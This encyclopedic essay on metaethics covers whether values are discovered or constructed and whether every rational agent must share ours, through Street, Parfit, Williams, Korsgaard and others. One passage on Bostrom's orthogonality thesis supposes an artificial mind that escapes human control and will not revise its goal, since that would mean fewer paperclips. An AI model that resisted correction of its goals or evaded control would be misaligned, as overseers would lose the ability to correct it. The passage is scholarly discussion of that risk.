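# Whether values are discovered or constructed, and whether every rational agent must share ours

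## The question and the terms it needs

Metaethics is the study of what moral and other value claims mean, what, if anything, makes them true, and how anyone could know them. It differs from ethics proper, which is about which acts are right and which lives are good. One long-running dispute in metaethics is whether humans discover values or construct them. A related dispute is whether an agent who reasoned without error, but wanted very different things from us, would eventually have to adopt our values.

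Suffering is a good first case because hardly anyone doubts that it is bad. Did people discover this, as they discovered that the heart pumps blood, or is suffering bad because creatures like us mind it? A burn or a broken bone seems bad by its very nature, which supports the first answer. Even the philosopher Sharon Street (2006), who rejects that answer in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, concedes that physical pain is one of the strongest temptations towards it. She points to patients who report, after certain drugs or operations, that they feel the same sensation as before but are no longer bothered by it. She then imagines another drug, one that makes a patient enjoy the sensation in his broken leg. He should still let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but Street finds it hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him any reason to end it. She concludes that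 the badness of pain depends, at least in part, on the sufferer's taking it to be bad.

### Attitudes, reasons and independence

An *evaluative attitude* is any state of valuing. Street includes desires, approval and disapproval, considered judgments about what one ought to do, and the unreflective sense that something calls for a response, which she thinks chimpanzees also have. An *evaluative truth*, if any exist, is a truth about what is good, worthwhile or wrong, or about what someone ought to do or has a reason to do.

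A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of doing, believing or feeling something. Ice on the road is a normative reason for a driver to slow down, even if she has not noticed it and is motivated only by the wish to be home by six. Philosophers who write "reason" without a qualifier usually mean this kind, so they often discuss the question about values as a question about what people have reason to do.

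*Value realism* is the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of everyone's evaluative attitudes, including the attitudes people would have on reflection. A realist can still accept that other evaluative questions, such as whether coriander is good, are a matter of taste. Realists disagree about what kind of fact a value fact is. *Naturalist realists* think value facts are, or consist in, natural facts of the kind the sciences study, much as water is H2O. *Non-naturalist realists* deny that value facts reduce to natural facts.

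"Independently" needs some care, since everyone agrees that moral facts about people depend partly on what those people want. Street gives the example of Hitler. If he had valued peace and universal human rights instead of dictatorial power and genocide, it would have been false that he was morally depraved. Realists accept this, because his values are part of what we are judging. They claim that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever stance anyone, including Hitler, takes on the matter, now or after reflection. Street calls this *stance-independence*, a term borrowed from the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau.

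The realist can apply the same distinction to pain. Perhaps nothing counts as pain unless the creature who has it minds it. But once the creature does mind it, the pain could be bad regardless of what anybody then thinks about its badness. Street would answer that minding is already an evaluative attitude, and that this attitude is what makes the pain bad. A sufferer's aversion seems partly a fact about the thing being judged, as Hitler's ambitions are, and partly a judgment of it, which is probably why each side claims pain as its own example.

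*Constructivism* is the main rival to realism. Constructivists hold that evaluative truths follow from the standpoint of agents who value or reason, and that no facts independent of that standpoint settle them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists deny that normative truths depend on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions of choice. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argues that such definitions, which centre on a procedure, are inadequate. She bases her own on the practical standpoint, the point of view of a creature that takes some things to matter. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her 2008 formula that for X to be a reason for an agent A to do Y is for the judgment that X is such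 a reason to withstand "scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons".

That formula allows people to be mistaken about their own reasons. Street explains such mistakes through *reflective equilibrium*, the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. Her example is a man who takes someone's membership of an "out-group" as a reason to treat that person worse. If he also believes that people deserve treatment according to what they have done, and would drop the out-group judgment after working this through, then he is wrong about his reasons today, however sure he feels. Realists and constructivists therefore agree that thinking a thing good does not make it good. They disagree about whether a person's whole set of attitudes can be mistaken. A realist holds that some value truths would stand even if everything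 we value, made consistent by reflection, went against them. Street denies this, so she has to accept that the man would be making no mistake about his reasons if his other values were nasty enough for the out-group judgment to survive scrutiny.

### Valued because valuable, or valuable because valued

The classic form of the dispute comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* follows Street in giving a secular version, which asks whether we value things because they are already valuable or whether our valuing them makes them valuable. The same question applies to wrongness (do we take cruelty to be wrong because it is wrong?) and to reasons. Realists take the first option in each case, and constructivists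 take the second.

The question is a rather coarse test. Old-fashioned subjectivists, who think that value simply depends on what people like or want, give the same answer as constructivists. Quasi-realists, such as Simon Blackburn, agree with realists that we value things because they are valuable, but reject the realist's account of what someone is doing when she makes a value judgment.

People can also answer differently for different parts of the field. John Rawls, who brought the term "constructivism" into moral theory in 1980, applied it to justice. T. M. Scanlon applies it to wrongness, holding that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Scanlon seems to favour non-naturalist realism about the reasons that make a rejection reasonable, which would make him a constructivist about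 wrongness but a realist about those reasons. Only constructivism about all reasons, such as Street's, offers a full alternative to realism.

### Truth, rationality and causes

People arguing about values tend to mix up three questions that have separate answers. The question about truth is what, if anything, makes it true that suffering is bad. The question about rationality is whether good reasoning alone determines an agent's aims or only helps the agent pursue aims it already has. The causal question is how humans came to have their values, which is a matter for biologists, psychologists and historians.

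The easiest mistake is to treat an account of what caused a value as an account of whether it is true. Natural selection presumably explains much of why people hate having their bones broken. This alone doesn't show whether broken bones are bad, because every belief has causes, including the belief that seven is a prime number. Street does argue against realism from evolution, but her argument also needs the premise that realists cannot explain why the values selection favoured should match the evaluative truths realists believe in. Her own view deliberately allows any causal explanation of our attitudes that the evidence supports, because it holds that those attitudes determine evaluative truth wherever they came from.

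Whether a moral claim is true is also a separate question from whether every rational agent must accept it. Proving that torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks would not prove that a torturer reasons badly, since he might reason very well and miss that one fact. Conversely, a proof that every reasoner is committed to valuing humanity would not show that the value of humanity existed before anyone reasoned.

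The question about rationality is also ambiguous, because "rational" can mean two things. *Procedural rationality* means reasoning well from one's own aims and beliefs by being consistent, fitting means to ends, and responding to information. *Substantive rationality* means responding correctly to the reasons there are, which may require having some aims and not others. A man might know all the relevant facts, want above all for other people to suffer, and pursue that aim efficiently and without contradicting himself. Such a man seems procedurally rational, but if his victims' suffering is a reason for him to stop, he is substantively irrational.

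The meaning of "Must a rational agent share our values?" therefore depends on the sense of "rational". In the substantive sense, a realist who thinks our values are roughly correct can answer yes almost by definition, since an agent who lacked them would be missing reasons. But that answer gives no ground for expecting a clever and consistent agent to end up caring about what we care about. In the procedural sense, the question is open, and constructivists split into two camps over it.

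*Kantian constructivists*, who take their lead from Immanuel Kant, hold that some substantive values follow from the standpoint of every rational agent. The obligations they hope to derive would bind, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "all rational beings", whatever those beings happened to want at the start. *Humean constructivists*, Street among them, name their view after David Hume and hold that the content of an agent's reasons depends on the values that agent happens to start with. Consistency and coherence constrain those reasons without dictating them, and two agents with very different starting points may end with different reasons and no mistake on either side. A Humean thus has little use for the gap between the two kinds of rationality. If the cruel man's reasons come entirely from his own values, and he has reasoned perfectly from them, then he has overlooked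 nothing. (Christine Korsgaard, the best-known Kantian constructivist, also contrasts "procedural" with "substantive", but she is classifying kinds of realism. By "procedural realism" she means that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them.)

The usual list includes two more positions. *Expressivists* hold that a value judgment fundamentally expresses an attitude or a plan rather than describing a fact; quasi-realism develops this idea. *Error theorists* agree with realists that value claims purport to state facts, but hold that there are no such facts, so claims like "suffering is bad" are all false.

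| Position | What makes value claims true | Must a procedurally rational agent share our values? |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | Facts that hold whatever anyone's attitudes; people discover them | No guarantee: the agent can miss them |
| Kantian constructivist | What follows from the standpoint of any rational agent | Yes, as regards the values that follow from that standpoint |
| Humean constructivist | What follows from the values an agent already has | No: it depends on where the agent starts |
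| Expressivist | Value judgments express attitudes or plans; any talk of their truth comes later | Nothing in the view ensures it |
| Error theorist | Nothing does: the claims are all false | No: there are no true values to share |

The table has no column for causes because all five positions can accept the same history of how human values arose, though they will disagree about what it implies. The other two columns vary independently. Kantians and Humeans agree that agents construct values but disagree about whether every agent must construct the same ones. Realists and Humeans can agree that the cruel man makes no logical error but disagree about whether he has got anything wrong. The realist's row does not fit every realist. The older rationalists whom Kant attacked, Leibniz and Christian Wolff, thought moral truths were independent of us and also open to rational insight, so they would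 expect more of a good reasoner than the table indicates.

Schwartz and Velasco (2019) observe that philosophers often contrast constructivism with realism, though some have argued that it is a form of realism. A constructivist's account of whose standpoint counts, and of what follows from that standpoint, is a better guide to their position than the label.

### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, last surveyed professional philosophers in 2020. Its *Survey Results* cover 1,785 respondents, though not everyone answered every question. The percentages below count those who accepted an answer or leaned towards it. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so the rows can add up to more than 100%.

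| Question | Answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Metaethics | Moral realism 62%, moral anti-realism 26%, other 13% | 1,719 |
| Morality | Naturalist realism 32%, non-naturalism 27%, constructivism 21%, expressivism 11%, error theory 5%, other 18% | 1,024 |
| Practical reason | Aristotelian 39%, Humean 31%, Kantian 19%, other 22% | 888 |
| Meaning of life | Subjective 33%, objective 32%, nonexistent 16%, other 29% | 1,725 |

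A clear majority of the philosophers who completed the PhilPapers survey favored moral realism, but fewer than a quarter of those invited completed it. The survey also offered labels without definitions, so a constructivist could honestly have chosen either "realism" or "anti-realism" on the broad question. When constructivism was an option, about a fifth chose it, and the two realist camps were close in size.

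The practical-reason row is the most relevant to whether rationality fixes an agent's ends. The Kantian answer, the only one of the three meant to apply to every rational agent as such, attracted the fewest people. Aristotelians generally tie reasons to what a good human life requires, so their answer doesn't settle what reasons a nonhuman agent has. Many philosophers seem to be confident that there are moral truths without thinking that reason alone would lead every rational agent to them.

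On the meaning of life, the respondents split almost evenly between "subjective" and "objective". About 1,070 of them favoured moral realism but only about 550 favoured an objective meaning of life, so at least 500 endorsed the first view without the second.

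## Coherent agents with aims no human shares

One way to test whether good reasoning settles an agent's aims is to imagine someone who reasons well but wants something bizarre. If reason alone could determine our ends, this person's thinking should contain a mistake. Street, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), calls such characters *ideally coherent eccentrics*. They are procedurally rational and fully informed, but their aims strike us as monstrous or pointless. Several philosophers invented the best-known examples, for quite different purposes.

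### A scratched finger and a well-kept lawn

The oldest example is from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume claimed that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does nothing "contrary to reason". He said the same of a man who chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, so he wasn't defending selfishness. He thought reason could neither approve nor condemn either preference.

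Hume's argument starts from the idea that reason deals in truth and falsehood. A belief can conflict with reason because it represents the world as being a certain way, and it may be wrong. A passion, which for Hume includes any desire, represents nothing. Being angry, he wrote, no more refers to something beyond itself than being thirsty or being more than five feet tall. A passion therefore can't be false, and so can't be contrary to reason. Hume accepted that people could call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, as a fear of burglars does when there are none, or when someone acting on it chooses means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the fault strictly speaking lies in the judgment.

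The man with the finger could easily have one of these faults. If he hates scratches because he wants a healthy finger, destroying the world would defeat his purpose, since it would destroy the finger too. Hume needs him to prefer, for its own sake, that the world and his finger both be destroyed rather than that his finger be scratched. Hume also needs the premise that desires represent nothing. Anyone who thinks that wanting a thing involves taking it to be good will say that desires can be mistaken in much the way beliefs can. The example therefore illustrates Hume's theory of desire but is not independent evidence for it.

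John Rawls gives a gentler example in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), of a man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-kept lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems. Rawls held that a person's good is whatever a rational plan of life would give that person, so he accepted that counting grass is this man's good. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as that the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid other people. But if the man naturally enjoys this and nothing else, and no one can change that, a rational plan for him will centre on counting grass.

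Rawls was talking only about what is good *for* the man who counts blades of grass. He derives his principles of justice separately, so he could say this without admitting that a torturer's plan of life gives the torturer any claim on his victims. The grass-counter also isn't very alien, because he enjoys what he does, and most people already accept that enjoyment is a reason to do something harmless. A purer case would be an agent who pursues such an aim without enjoying it.

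### Whether a bare urge counts as valuing

Elizabeth Anscombe doubted that people can want just anything. In *Intention* (1957), she imagined someone who says "I want a saucer of mud" and, when asked what for, replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. A patient listener would then try to find out what seems desirable about the mud, such as whether it symbolizes something, delights him, or gives him something to call his own. Anscombe thought that without some such answer, we can't make sense of him as wanting the mud.

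Anscombe's requirement is easy to meet and has little to do with morality. It rules out only an agent who sees no good at all in what he pursues. She thought that even Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who resolves to make evil his good, could meet it by saying what good he saw in doing so, such as keeping his will unsubmissive. A torturer who finds his victims' screams delightful would meet it too.

Warren Quinn described such an agent in *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993). He imagines himself in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn couldn't see how this state would give him even a weak reason to turn on a radio, and few readers have disagreed.

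It's doubtful that the man with the radios values anything, though he is consistent and efficient at what he does. Suppose he also plans his walks to pass electrical shops, is disappointed when a radio turns out to be broken, and refuses a pill that would remove the urge because then all those radios would stay silent. He then begins to look like someone to whom working radios matter. If he would gladly take the pill, the urge is more like an itch.

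Humeans can therefore accept Quinn's verdict. They derive reasons from what an agent values, and a mere disposition to move one's hand towards a dial isn't valuing. But they must then explain what valuing is, since Street's broad list of evaluative attitudes includes desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Humean constructivists still have to settle whether desire is evaluative or merely psychological. If it is merely psychological, the urge to turn on radios seems to count as a desire. If it is evaluative, Humeans have to explain what it is to see something as worth having without appealing to independent facts about worth.

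### Gibbard's anorexic and Gibbard's Caligula

Allan Gibbard invented two people who clearly value something. The first, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), is an ideally coherent anorexic, a woman who starves herself to death for the sake of a trim figure. She knows exactly what will happen, and her preferences are entirely consistent. Anorexia commonly involves distorted beliefs and inner conflict, but Gibbard stipulated that she has neither.

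Gibbard wanted to know what people mean when they call a choice rational. If "rational" just meant "coherent", everyone who understood her case would have to agree that it is rational for her to starve. But most people would say it makes no sense for her to starve, and she would disagree. As an expressivist, he holds that calling a choice rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it. She accepts norms that permit starving for a figure and we accept norms that forbid it, so the disagreement can continue even when both sides are fully coherent.

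In *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, Gibbard describes an agent named after the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, in himself and in others. A single fully coherent valuer without that commitment would refute her, and Gibbard's Caligula may be one.

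### The man who does not mind future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has been discussed in the most detail. Parfit describes a hedonist who cares a great deal about how his future experiences will feel, and cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He will therefore choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as anyone would. Parfit concludes that this pattern of concern is irrational, since the man prefers the agony only because it will fall on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it.

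Parfit also describes a man who cares greatly about the welfare of everyone within a mile of him and very little about anyone further away. Both this man and the previous one use an arbitrary line to decide whether suffering matters. If Parfit is right, both are substantively irrational, however well they pursue their aims.

Street replies that readers accept this verdict because they haven't imagined the man in enough detail. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell describes the two ways she fills in the case, then adds a third.

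On her first reading, the man's preferences change at midnight. This fits Parfit's wording, in which the man cares about Tuesday's pain once Tuesday arrives. If the Tuesday operation hurts to degree 9 and the Wednesday one to degree 2, then on Monday he counts Tuesday's pain as nothing, compares 0 with 2, and books Tuesday. At midnight he compares 9 with 2 and wants to postpone. If he foresees this on Monday, he may pay a nonrefundable deposit or ask the nurses to lock the door, and on Tuesday he will try to undo these arrangements. A hospital that charged for each change of date could take his money on Monday for moving the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and again on Tuesday for moving it back, leaving him with his original appointment.

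Something has clearly gone wrong here, but it's hard to say that any one person has reasoned badly. The man's Monday preferences are consistent with each other, and so are his Tuesday preferences. Street describes the stages of his life as at war with each other. Chappell agrees that it is almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday, and asks whether the earlier stages wrong the Tuesday stage by making it suffer against its will. That is a moral question about how one stage treats another, whereas Parfit's claim was that the man is irrational. People who set an early alarm at night and curse it in the morning experience a milder version of the same conflict.

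Some philosophers in the Humean tradition would still find fault with the man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Lenman, who combines constructivism with expressivism, holds that agents must integrate their commitments across time if they are to deliberate about reasons at all. A man who makes plans every Monday that he will object to on Tuesday doesn't meet that standard. But his fault would be incoherence, and he could correct it by remaining indifferent to what happens to him on Tuesdays when they arrive.

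On Street's second reading, the man is indifferent to Tuesday pain before, during and after it. Since he doesn't mind the pain even while he has it, he may feel a kind of emotional calm, and perhaps he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. He also resembles patients whose pain stops bothering them after certain drugs or operations. If having the operation on Tuesday won't make him suffer, booking it for that day looks quite sensible.

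Chappell thinks that this second man, whom Street calls Indy, is no longer an example of what Parfit described. Perhaps some odd evolutionary history has left Indy detached from pain for one day each week. His detachment doesn't depend on any belief about the date. Locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he might notice one morning that he no longer cared about his pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His pain feels different on that day, so his preferences may depend on how the pain feels rather than on the date. Many people would prefer a pain that won't make them suffer, whatever day it falls on.

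To isolate the date, Chappell describes a third man whose psychology is the same all week and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such. Whether this man minds a pain depends on what day he thinks it is. If he wrongly believes that it is Wednesday, a Tuesday pain will be as agonising to him as any other. Chappell then offers him a choice between two experiences produced by a machine. One is intense suffering on Tuesday, with the machine first convincing him, if necessary, that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain. The other is moderate suffering on Wednesday. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays must choose the intense suffering.

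Indy faces the same choice, and Chappell argues that either answer hurts Street's case. If Indy picks the moderate suffering on Wednesday, he is sane, but he does care about suffering on Tuesdays and had just never faced any. If he picks the intense suffering on Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable. Chappell concludes that genuine Future Tuesday Indifference seems as irrational as ever.

This restores much of what Parfit needed. The suffering is as bad as on any other day and the man's preferences don't change at midnight, so only the date can explain his choice. Parfit's critics can no longer deflect the charge of irrationality by saying that the man is really two agents or isn't really suffering.

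But it's still not obvious which rule of reasoning he breaks. He ranks futures by how much he will suffer on every day except Tuesday, and that ranking is complete and consistent. He would choose the same way on Monday and, if he knew the date, on Tuesday, so the hospital can't collect its double fee. He also needs no false beliefs when he makes his choice. He seems to make no mistake by Street's own formula too, on which a reason is whatever survives scrutiny from a person's other judgments. The deceived man judges that he has every reason to stop the pain, but he would drop that judgment if he learned that it was Tuesday.

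The remaining complaint is that his exception is arbitrary. If arbitrary exceptions violate good reasoning in the way that contradictions do, then he is procedurally irrational, and a Humean could say so without believing in independent facts about value. But people make many exceptions, such as caring more about their own children's pain than a stranger's, or more about next week's pain than next year's. To call those exceptions reasonable and the Tuesday one arbitrary, we need a view about which differences matter, and Humeans, unlike realists, don't believe in facts of that kind. So Chappell's version preserves Parfit's intuition, but it doesn't show that the man is irrational by standards a Humean already accepts.

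### What a coherent eccentric can prove

A thought experiment of this kind can support three claims: that the agent is conceivable, that it is procedurally rational, and that it makes no mistake. Readers can easily slide from the first claim to the last because a well-told story makes the character seem possible and competent, and competent people usually get things right.

Most philosophers grant that Caligula is conceivable, in that his description contains no obvious contradiction. Anscombe's requirement would exclude agents who see nothing in what they pursue, but Caligula can see plenty in it. Most philosophers, including many realists, also grant that he could be procedurally rational, but Kantians disagree. Korsgaard's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, is a Mafioso who can't justify his conduct on universal principles and therefore fails as a rational agent.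 She would expect the same hidden failure in Caligula. Imagining him, however vividly, can't settle whether her argument works, because people can also seem to imagine someone squaring the circle with ruler and compass until a proof shows that nobody could. A coherent Caligula is impossible in the same way if her argument works, and a counterexample to it if it doesn't.

The claim that he makes no mistake needs a further premise, and it helps to write the argument out:

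1. Caligula commits no procedural error.
2. An agent's aims can be mistaken only if the agent has committed a procedural error.
3. So Caligula's aims are not mistaken.

The second premise is roughly the Humean view, and nothing in the story supports it. A realist can argue that the premise is false because Caligula's aims are obviously mistaken even though he commits no procedural error. Parfit uses his example of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays in this way, and later argued similarly from the reason everyone seems to have to avoid future agony. Street keeps the premise and accepts that Caligula has reason to torture people. Lenman, whose sympathies are also Humean, agrees that Caligula's reflection needn't be faulty, but thinks that people deliberating together over time must still rule out torture for fun. In Lenman's view, Caligula represents a political breakdown.

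The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that an artificial mind could combine nearly any level of intelligence with nearly any final goal, including counting grains of sand or making paperclips. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence he means skill at finding means to ends, so the thesis leaves open whether such goals are mistaken, and a realist can accept it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates it as the claim that great intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, not even "the objective moral good".

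Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that "intelligence" is being used in two senses. The thesis holds for skill in pursuing a given goal, but a mind with the general intelligence to escape human control could presumably also reflect on its goals and revise them. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), replies that such a mind might know what it ought to do and not care, since changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis, arguing that what an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts it and treats asking whether a goal is worth pursuing as a matter of wisdom, separate from intelligence.

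### Judging minds unlike our own

We need little intuition to check whether a set of preferences is consistent, as the hospital fees show, but a great deal to judge whether a consistent agent is nevertheless mistaken. We also have reasons to distrust our intuitions about agents like these.

We learned to detect irrationality by dealing with humans. A person who claimed not to care about Tuesdays would almost certainly be joking, confused or ill. Rawls's first thought about the man who counts blades of grass was that he might be neurotic, and Anscombe's listener keeps looking for a hidden point in wanting a saucer of mud. Looking for such explanations is a good habit with humans. But the philosopher has stipulated that there is nothing hidden, and it's doubtful that our intuitions fully adjust to that.

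The coherent Caligula's only aim is that others suffer. He needn't enjoy their suffering, he wants admiration only if it gets him more victims, and he would give up his own life if that increased the total suffering. He is hardly recognisable as a person, but readers probably carry over human traits and picture an angry, vain man enjoying himself. Some of our certainty that he is mistaken may be horror at what he does, which would be just as appropriate if he were making no mistake. Horror can't be the whole explanation, however, because Parfit's man harms nobody else and still strikes most people as irrational.

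Street and Chappell try to correct for this in opposite ways. Street adds detail so that we respond to the agent described rather than to a human being with one odd trait, but each detail can bring in something else to respond to, as Indy's calm did. Chappell strips the case down until only the date varies, which leaves us knowing almost nothing about the man. The one reader who commented on Chappell's post agreed that the man seemed irrational, but also reported mentally filling in details that the story left undefined.

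Street can't simply dismiss these intuitions as unreliable, because she uses them too. Her defence of Indy depends on our finding him reasonable once we picture him clearly, and he is as strange as the man Chappell puts in his place. If our reactions to both are worthless, Parfit loses an argument for realism. Street loses only her reply to that argument, but she would still need another reason to say that an agent like Caligula has overlooked nothing.

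## Whether reasons depend on what an agent wants

An argument by the English philosopher Bernard Williams supports the view that an agent like Caligula overlooks nothing, and it doesn't rely on our intuitions about strange minds. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Williams started from the fact that people sometimes act on the reasons they have. He concluded that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could lead them to it.

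### What deliberation can add and take away

Williams called those existing motivations the agent's *subjective motivational set*. The set includes desires, but also loyalties, long-term projects, habits of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, none of which has to be selfish. An *internal* reason depends on something in the set, whereas an *external* reason would hold whatever the set contained.

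The simplest internal theory is that people have a reason to do whatever serves one of their desires. Williams thought this too simple. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he is wrong, because his desire to drink from that bottle rests on a false belief. If he does drink it, the belief explains his action and shows that he acted rationally given what he believed. People can also have internal reasons they don't know about, like the driver who wants to get home and hasn't noticed the ice.

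Williams thought deliberation covers much more than finding means to ends. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would make one. Someone with two aims may find that he can achieve both by pursuing them in turn, and if he can't, he has to decide which he cares about more. Deliberation can also involve imagination. A woman who is keen to emigrate might picture an ordinary winter week in the new country and lose the desire to go, or picture something she had never considered and come to want it. A person's set of motivations therefore changes as he thinks, and if he deliberates well he may discover reasons he would once have denied having.

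Suppose a man needs medicine but says he has no interest in his health. We would normally suspect that at some level he must want to be well. Williams accepts, however, that the man has no reason to take the medicine if he really doesn't want to be well, no false belief explains his indifference, and he couldn't reach the motive from anything else he cares about. Williams adds that these are strong assumptions, and that we seldom know them to be true.

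### The case against external reasons

His main example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James that Benjamin Britten made into an opera. Owen's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivational set would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. His family wouldn't withdraw their demand if they learned this, so they seem to be claiming that he has an external reason. Williams's argument that he has no such reason can be set out in four steps:

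1. A consideration is a reason for someone to act only if it could motivate him to act.
2. If it doesn't motivate him yet, he must be able to acquire the motivation by deliberating correctly.
3. Correct deliberation can produce a new motivation only from motivations he already has.
4. So he has a reason to act only if correct deliberation could lead him there from his existing motivations.

The second premise rules out other ways of changing Owen's mind. If his family's speeches simply swept him along, that wouldn't show that he had the reason all along. Williams allows that *believing* family honour to be a reason could move Owen to enlist. But if Owen believed that, he would already have a new disposition in his set, and so an internal reason. It is hard to explain how Owen, starting without that disposition, could arrive at the belief by thinking correctly.

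Williams thinks we can still criticize people whose motives we deplore. We can call a man cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, and say that things would be much nicer if he cared about others. Williams objects only to adding that the man is irrational. He calls that charge "bluff" when the speaker has given up the claim that the man's own motivations would lead him to behave better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) describes a conflict between the view that reasons depend on desires and two common beliefs about morality. One is that some acts, such as ordering a genocide, are wrong whatever the person who does them wants. The other is that if an act is wrong for someone, he has a reason not to do it. On the desire-based view, a man whose desires all favour genocide has no reason to refrain, so the three claims can't all be true. Gilbert Harman accepted a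 kind of relativism about what is wrong. Philippa Foot argued that a man might act wrongly without having any reason to do otherwise. J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce defended error theory on the ground that moral claims presuppose external reasons and that no such reasons exist. Many other philosophers prefer to reject the desire-based view, so they need to find a fault in arguments like Williams's.

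### What it takes for a reason to be able to motivate

The phrase "could motivate him" in the first premise is ambiguous. On a weak reading, it means that the consideration would motivate him if he were rational, or perhaps virtuous. Few philosophers object to that, but it implies that a vicious man may have reasons that nothing in his present psychology would allow him to be moved by. On a strong reading, it means that the consideration could motivate him given the attitudes he actually has. This reading supports Williams's conclusion almost immediately, but his opponents have no reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the usual version of the argument needs the weak reading to make one premise plausible and the strong reading for another.

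Stephen Finlay (2009) avoids this slide by taking Williams to mean that a reason is a consideration that would explain a person's action, or at least some motivation to act, if the person were free of error and ignorance. Owen's family tradition can't explain anything he would do under those conditions, because he has no disposition to respond to it. The argument then works, but only for readers who accept that account of what a reason is. Someone could reply that a reason to enlist explains why enlisting would be a good thing to do, rather than why anyone does it.

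Even the weak reading faces a counterexample, which Michael Smith credits to Gary Watson. A squash player who has just lost is so angry that he may smash the winner's face with his racket if he crosses the court to shake hands. He has a good reason to stay where he is. But a fully rational version of him wouldn't be in a rage, so he wouldn't have this reason and couldn't be motivated by it. Williams's own formula fits this case better than one that appeals to a perfectly rational agent, since an angry man can deliberate about his own temper.

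### Korsgaard on the motives of a rational agent

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, agrees that reasons must be able to motivate, but thinks that this leaves open what pure reason can motivate people to do. She distinguishes *content scepticism*, the doubt that reason alone can determine what anyone should aim at, from *motivational scepticism*, the doubt that reason alone can move anyone to act. She argues that the second doubt depends on the first. If reason did yield a substantive principle, it would move people insofar as they were rational, just as a sound argument would convince them. If the principle failed to move someone, that could be because he was not fully rational.

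In *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Russell sets out Korsgaard's reasoning in detail before disputing it. Korsgaard points out that people can fail to respond even to the most basic practical reasons. A person may want an end, see an obvious and sufficient means to it, and still not take the means because of rage, grief or illness. Hume would have to say that the person didn't really want the end, or wanted something else more. Korsgaard calls the failure "true irrationality". If she is right, the fact that a consideration doesn't motivate someone doesn't prove that it isn't a reason for them.

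She applies the same thought to the premise that deliberation works only from existing motivations. Every rational being's motivational set could include a capacity to respond to pure reason. Williams's formula would then be true, but every rational agent, including Caligula, could still reach some of the same reasons. The formula excludes such reasons only if we assume in advance that the set contains no such capacity.

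Russell objects that Korsgaard never explains how reason alone sets a body in motion. He argues that her comparison with belief is weak here because accepting a conclusion doesn't require anyone to move. He compares her account to one that explains why a damp object failed to catch fire but not how a flame sets anything alight. A Humean can at least point to a desire as the source of the motion.

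The Humean's explanation isn't complete either. Korsgaard's example of the person who doesn't take the obvious means shows that a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it don't automatically produce an action. Humeans also have to assume that the agent is disposed to combine the two, and it isn't obvious why that disposition should be less mysterious than a disposition to act on principle. But Korsgaard's reply only leaves open the possibility that agents act on principle. To show that Caligula has a reason to stop, she needs a specific principle and a proof that every rational agent is committed to it.

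### McDowell on conversion

John McDowell, in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), rejects the premise that a person has a reason only if they could reach it by deliberating correctly. He thinks learning to see certain reasons may take something more like a conversion, which he describes as "a transition to deliberating correctly, not one effected by deliberating correctly" (quoted in Cadilha, *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, 2019).

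Her example is someone who sees a passer-by drop a wallet. A person with a decent upbringing sees that as a reason to give the wallet back. Someone brought up badly may not, and there may be no argument based on what he already cares about that would lead him to return it. McDowell would say the reason was there anyway, and the man lacks the training to notice it. People can likewise miss what is good in a piece of music until they have learned to listen, and an argument is unlikely to make them enjoy it.

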